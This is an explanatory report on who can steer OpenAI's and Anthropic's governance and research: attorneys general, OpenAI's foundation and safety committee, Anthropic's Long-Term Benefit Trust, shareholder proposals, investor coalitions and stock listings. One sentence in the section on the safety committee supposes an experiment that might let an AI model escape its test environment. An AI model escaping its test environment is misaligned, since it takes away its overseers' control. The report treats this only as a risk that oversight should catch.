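Attorneys general enforce charities' duties because the people a charity serves are usually too numerous or scattered to do it themselves. OpenAI is an extreme case. Its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Delaware's attorney general represents them.

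The people a public benefit corporation affects have no such representative. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the different interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, a court will normally accept the decision of directors who were well informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

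### How OpenAI's restructuring changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and in 2019 added a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit would pay for charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The change would have ended most of the attorneys general's power over the business, because they could oversee it only through the charity that controlled it.

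Two coalitions asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Not For Private Gain included former OpenAI employees, and EyesOnOpenAI brought together dozens of California nonprofits. OpenAI (2025) answered one petition in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company said it was meeting its legal obligations and noted that Elon Musk was already litigating some of the same arguments.

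By then OpenAI had conceded the main point, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The coalitions deserve some of the credit, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, months before Not For Private Gain's first letter.

The officials were in a strong position because SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, could have reduced its funding if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025. Bonta was ready to sue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*. OpenAI had some leverage too. Before promising to stay, it spent months reminding the state how many jobs and how much money California would lose if the company left.

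### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object in return for commitments. The table sorts the main ones in OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

| Commitment | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards and halt the release of a model | Releases, and possibly research |
| Directors may consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security | Releases, and possibly research |
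| The company must give the foundation the research, models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge | Research |
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Governance |
| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | Governance |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter | Information |
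| Both headquarters stay in California | Jobs and taxes |

The foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth roughly $130 billion. It has promised $25 billion for work on diseases and "AI resilience", but gave no timetable. The promised sum is hundreds of times the budget of Britain's Alignment Project.

The safety committee can clearly veto releases, but it is less clear whether it could stop a training run or an experiment. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the company must give it an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. An experiment that might let a model escape its test environment ought to count as such an action. But the committee's exact powers are set out in a document from September 2024, and Not For Private Gain complains in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025)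 that OpenAI had not published it.

The commitment on research and staff is the only one that could let the foundation direct research as well as veto it. If the foundation and the company disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. In principle, the board could ask for a team of OpenAI researchers to spend a year on a neglected disease or a method of controlling AI. Unlike OpenAI's earlier 20% promise, none of the commitments sets aside a share of computing power for safety.

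These powers matter only if the foundation's directors choose to use them, and at the time of the agreement all but one of the directors also sat on the company's board. A director who intervened over safety might be overruling a decision he or she had approved as a member of the company's board. Not For Private Gain also found a financial incentive to hurry. The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

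The attorneys general also made the company adopt OpenAI's 2018 charter as its guiding principles. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it instead. Keeping that promise would transform the company's research agenda. But the charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that the promise is legally binding.

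The coalition still considered the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal. The coalition cannot enforce the California agreement itself, because only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to it. Disputes under the agreement go to a San Francisco court. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so campaigners can at least press the officials to act.

### The first year

Delaware gave OpenAI one year to have at least two foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first such director. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Christiano attends the company's board as a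 non-voting observer. The appointment seems to meet both Delaware's requirement and Not For Private Gain's request for a new director with relevant expertise.

The rest is harder to judge because the meetings with the attorneys general are private and the California agreement does not require the safety committee to publish its decisions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies have to disclose so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well they are governed. Just after the deal, OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters (2025) asked for details of how it would protect the foundation's independence. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a deputy still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. If the committee never steps in, outsiders cannot tell whether it is satisfied with the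 company's decisions or too weak to challenge them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on and has no parent charity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, while Anthropic's seven founders control the votes for the other three.

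Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's lawyers, and they describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have chosen their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, but it may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data.

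*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), says the trust also gets advance notice of some major actions, including certain transfers of a highly capable model. The post presumes the trustees would rely on their directors to stop anything they disliked. A Wall Street Journal article, republished in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust itself can block important decisions.

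The trustees can influence research indirectly, by choosing directors who care about safety. A majority of the board could presumably replace the chief executive or demand a different budget. But Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions such as the release of a dangerous model to go to the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership in October 2026 partly supports this view. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty.

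Vacancies have also weakened the trust's control of the board. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and had not been replaced by early October. That left the trust with three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

Some critics complain that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust answer too much to investors. Morley and his co-authors wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

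The other complaint is that the trustees do not answer to the public. No attorney general has the role that Bonta and Jennings had at OpenAI. A citizen who thinks the trustees have neglected humanity's interests cannot sue them or vote them out, and as of early October could not read the trust agreement to learn what the trustees had promised. Publishing the agreement would be an easy improvement, but it would give the citizen better grounds for criticism and no new power.

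### How a shareholder proposal works

Anyone with a modest investment in a listed American company can ask its other shareholders to vote on a proposal. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, the process had four steps.

1. An investor who has held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words.
2. The company prints it in the voting materials for the annual meeting, persuades the investor to withdraw it, or finds legal grounds to leave it out.
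3. Shareholders vote. Pension funds and fund managers cast most of the votes at large companies, usually before the meeting.
4. If the proposal wins a majority, the directors decide whether to follow it, because nearly all proposals are worded as requests.

A company may leave shareholder proposals about its "ordinary business" out of its proxy statement, including those that try to manage the company in detail. Meta could almost certainly leave out a proposal that it move 500 researchers from advertising to AI safety. Investors therefore ask for reports on risks or changes to board oversight, which affect research less directly. In January 2024 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let Apple and Disney leave out requests for reports on their use of AI. But in November 2025 the staff said it would stop ruling on most such disputes for the coming proxy season,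 which made it easier for companies to omit proposals.

The votes below, all from 2023 and 2024, show how proposals on AI have done at four large companies. The percentages are rounded.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal requested | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from AI | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
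| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

All five proposals lost. Those at Meta and Alphabet could hardly have won, because the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he voted against the proposal and every other shareholder voted, the 17% in favor would be about 44% of the other shareholders' votes (17 ÷ 39). The real figure was probably higher, since many small shareholders never vote. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 51% of the votes, the same calculation gives 37%.

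No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon, so the shareholder proposals there failed because most investors sided with management. The 36% support at Microsoft was high for a proposal of this kind, and directors often respond to such results even though they don't have to. Training data is also closer to research than the subjects of the other proposals. But a report on data Microsoft has already obtained would still leave its researchers free to choose their next project.

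### The investor coalition

Large investors can also talk to companies without calling a vote. Since 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social effects, has organized a coalition to talk to companies about AI. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, managing $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil-society groups, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

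The coalition first asked 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition that it had prompted or hastened their decision. Others may well have published principles anyway, because ChatGPT appeared two months after the campaign began and put technology companies under pressure to address AI publicly.

In 2024 the coalition began asking for more, including board oversight, evidence that companies apply their principles, and assessments of how AI affects human rights. Progress has been slower. Of the 200 companies the alliance tracks, 71 had published principles by September 2024, up from 52 a year earlier. But the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, and few companies explained how they applied their principles.

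52 of the 76 companies that the coalition approached have responded in some way since 2022. The largest American cloud companies, which supply AI developers with computing power, have mostly avoided dialogue. They may be able to do so because they have plenty of willing investors. The coalition's four main requests concern how companies govern and use AI, not how they divide staff or computing power among research questions.

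### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI filed confidential listing documents in June without settling on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

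A listed company must publish audited accounts and regular financial reports, describe its main risks and disclose important events promptly. Investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's filing has already revealed how much the company spends on computing, that most of this goes to research and development, and part of its research agenda. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. But securities law protects investors, so a company need not list its experiments or say how much computing power goes to safety unless the omission would mislead investors about the value of their shares.

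Those disclosures could also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Investors who bought shares because of that plan have a reason to object if the company pauses automated research, and the directors would have to weigh their objection against the public benefit.

The new shareholders have very little power to object, or to ask for more safety, by voting. The founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including shareholder proposals (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). All public shareholders together have 49.9%, so the founders could defeat a proposal that every public shareholder supported. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

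*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in proportion to the public's votes. The founders' share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's special share has no expiry date, so the trustees would then be the strongest force on the board.

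The listing did greatly reduce the stake shareholders need to sue over Anthropic's public benefit duty. While the company was private, they needed 2% of it, which would be worth $30 billion at the listing price. They now need $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000. A pension fund could easily qualify, and so could a few wealthy people who agree with November's statement that Anthropic is unsafe. They would still have to show that no sensible person could approve the directors' decision, and a judge who agreed would be more likely to order the board to reconsider than to choose the company's research. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety could bring the same kind of suit.

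OpenAI's shareholders would have different rights if it listed its shares under its present structure. Only the foundation can appoint directors, and the company needs its approval to issue shares that carry a vote on appointments. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but the foundation's shares count in that vote, and the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these other shareholders would use this power against directors who put the mission ahead of profit.
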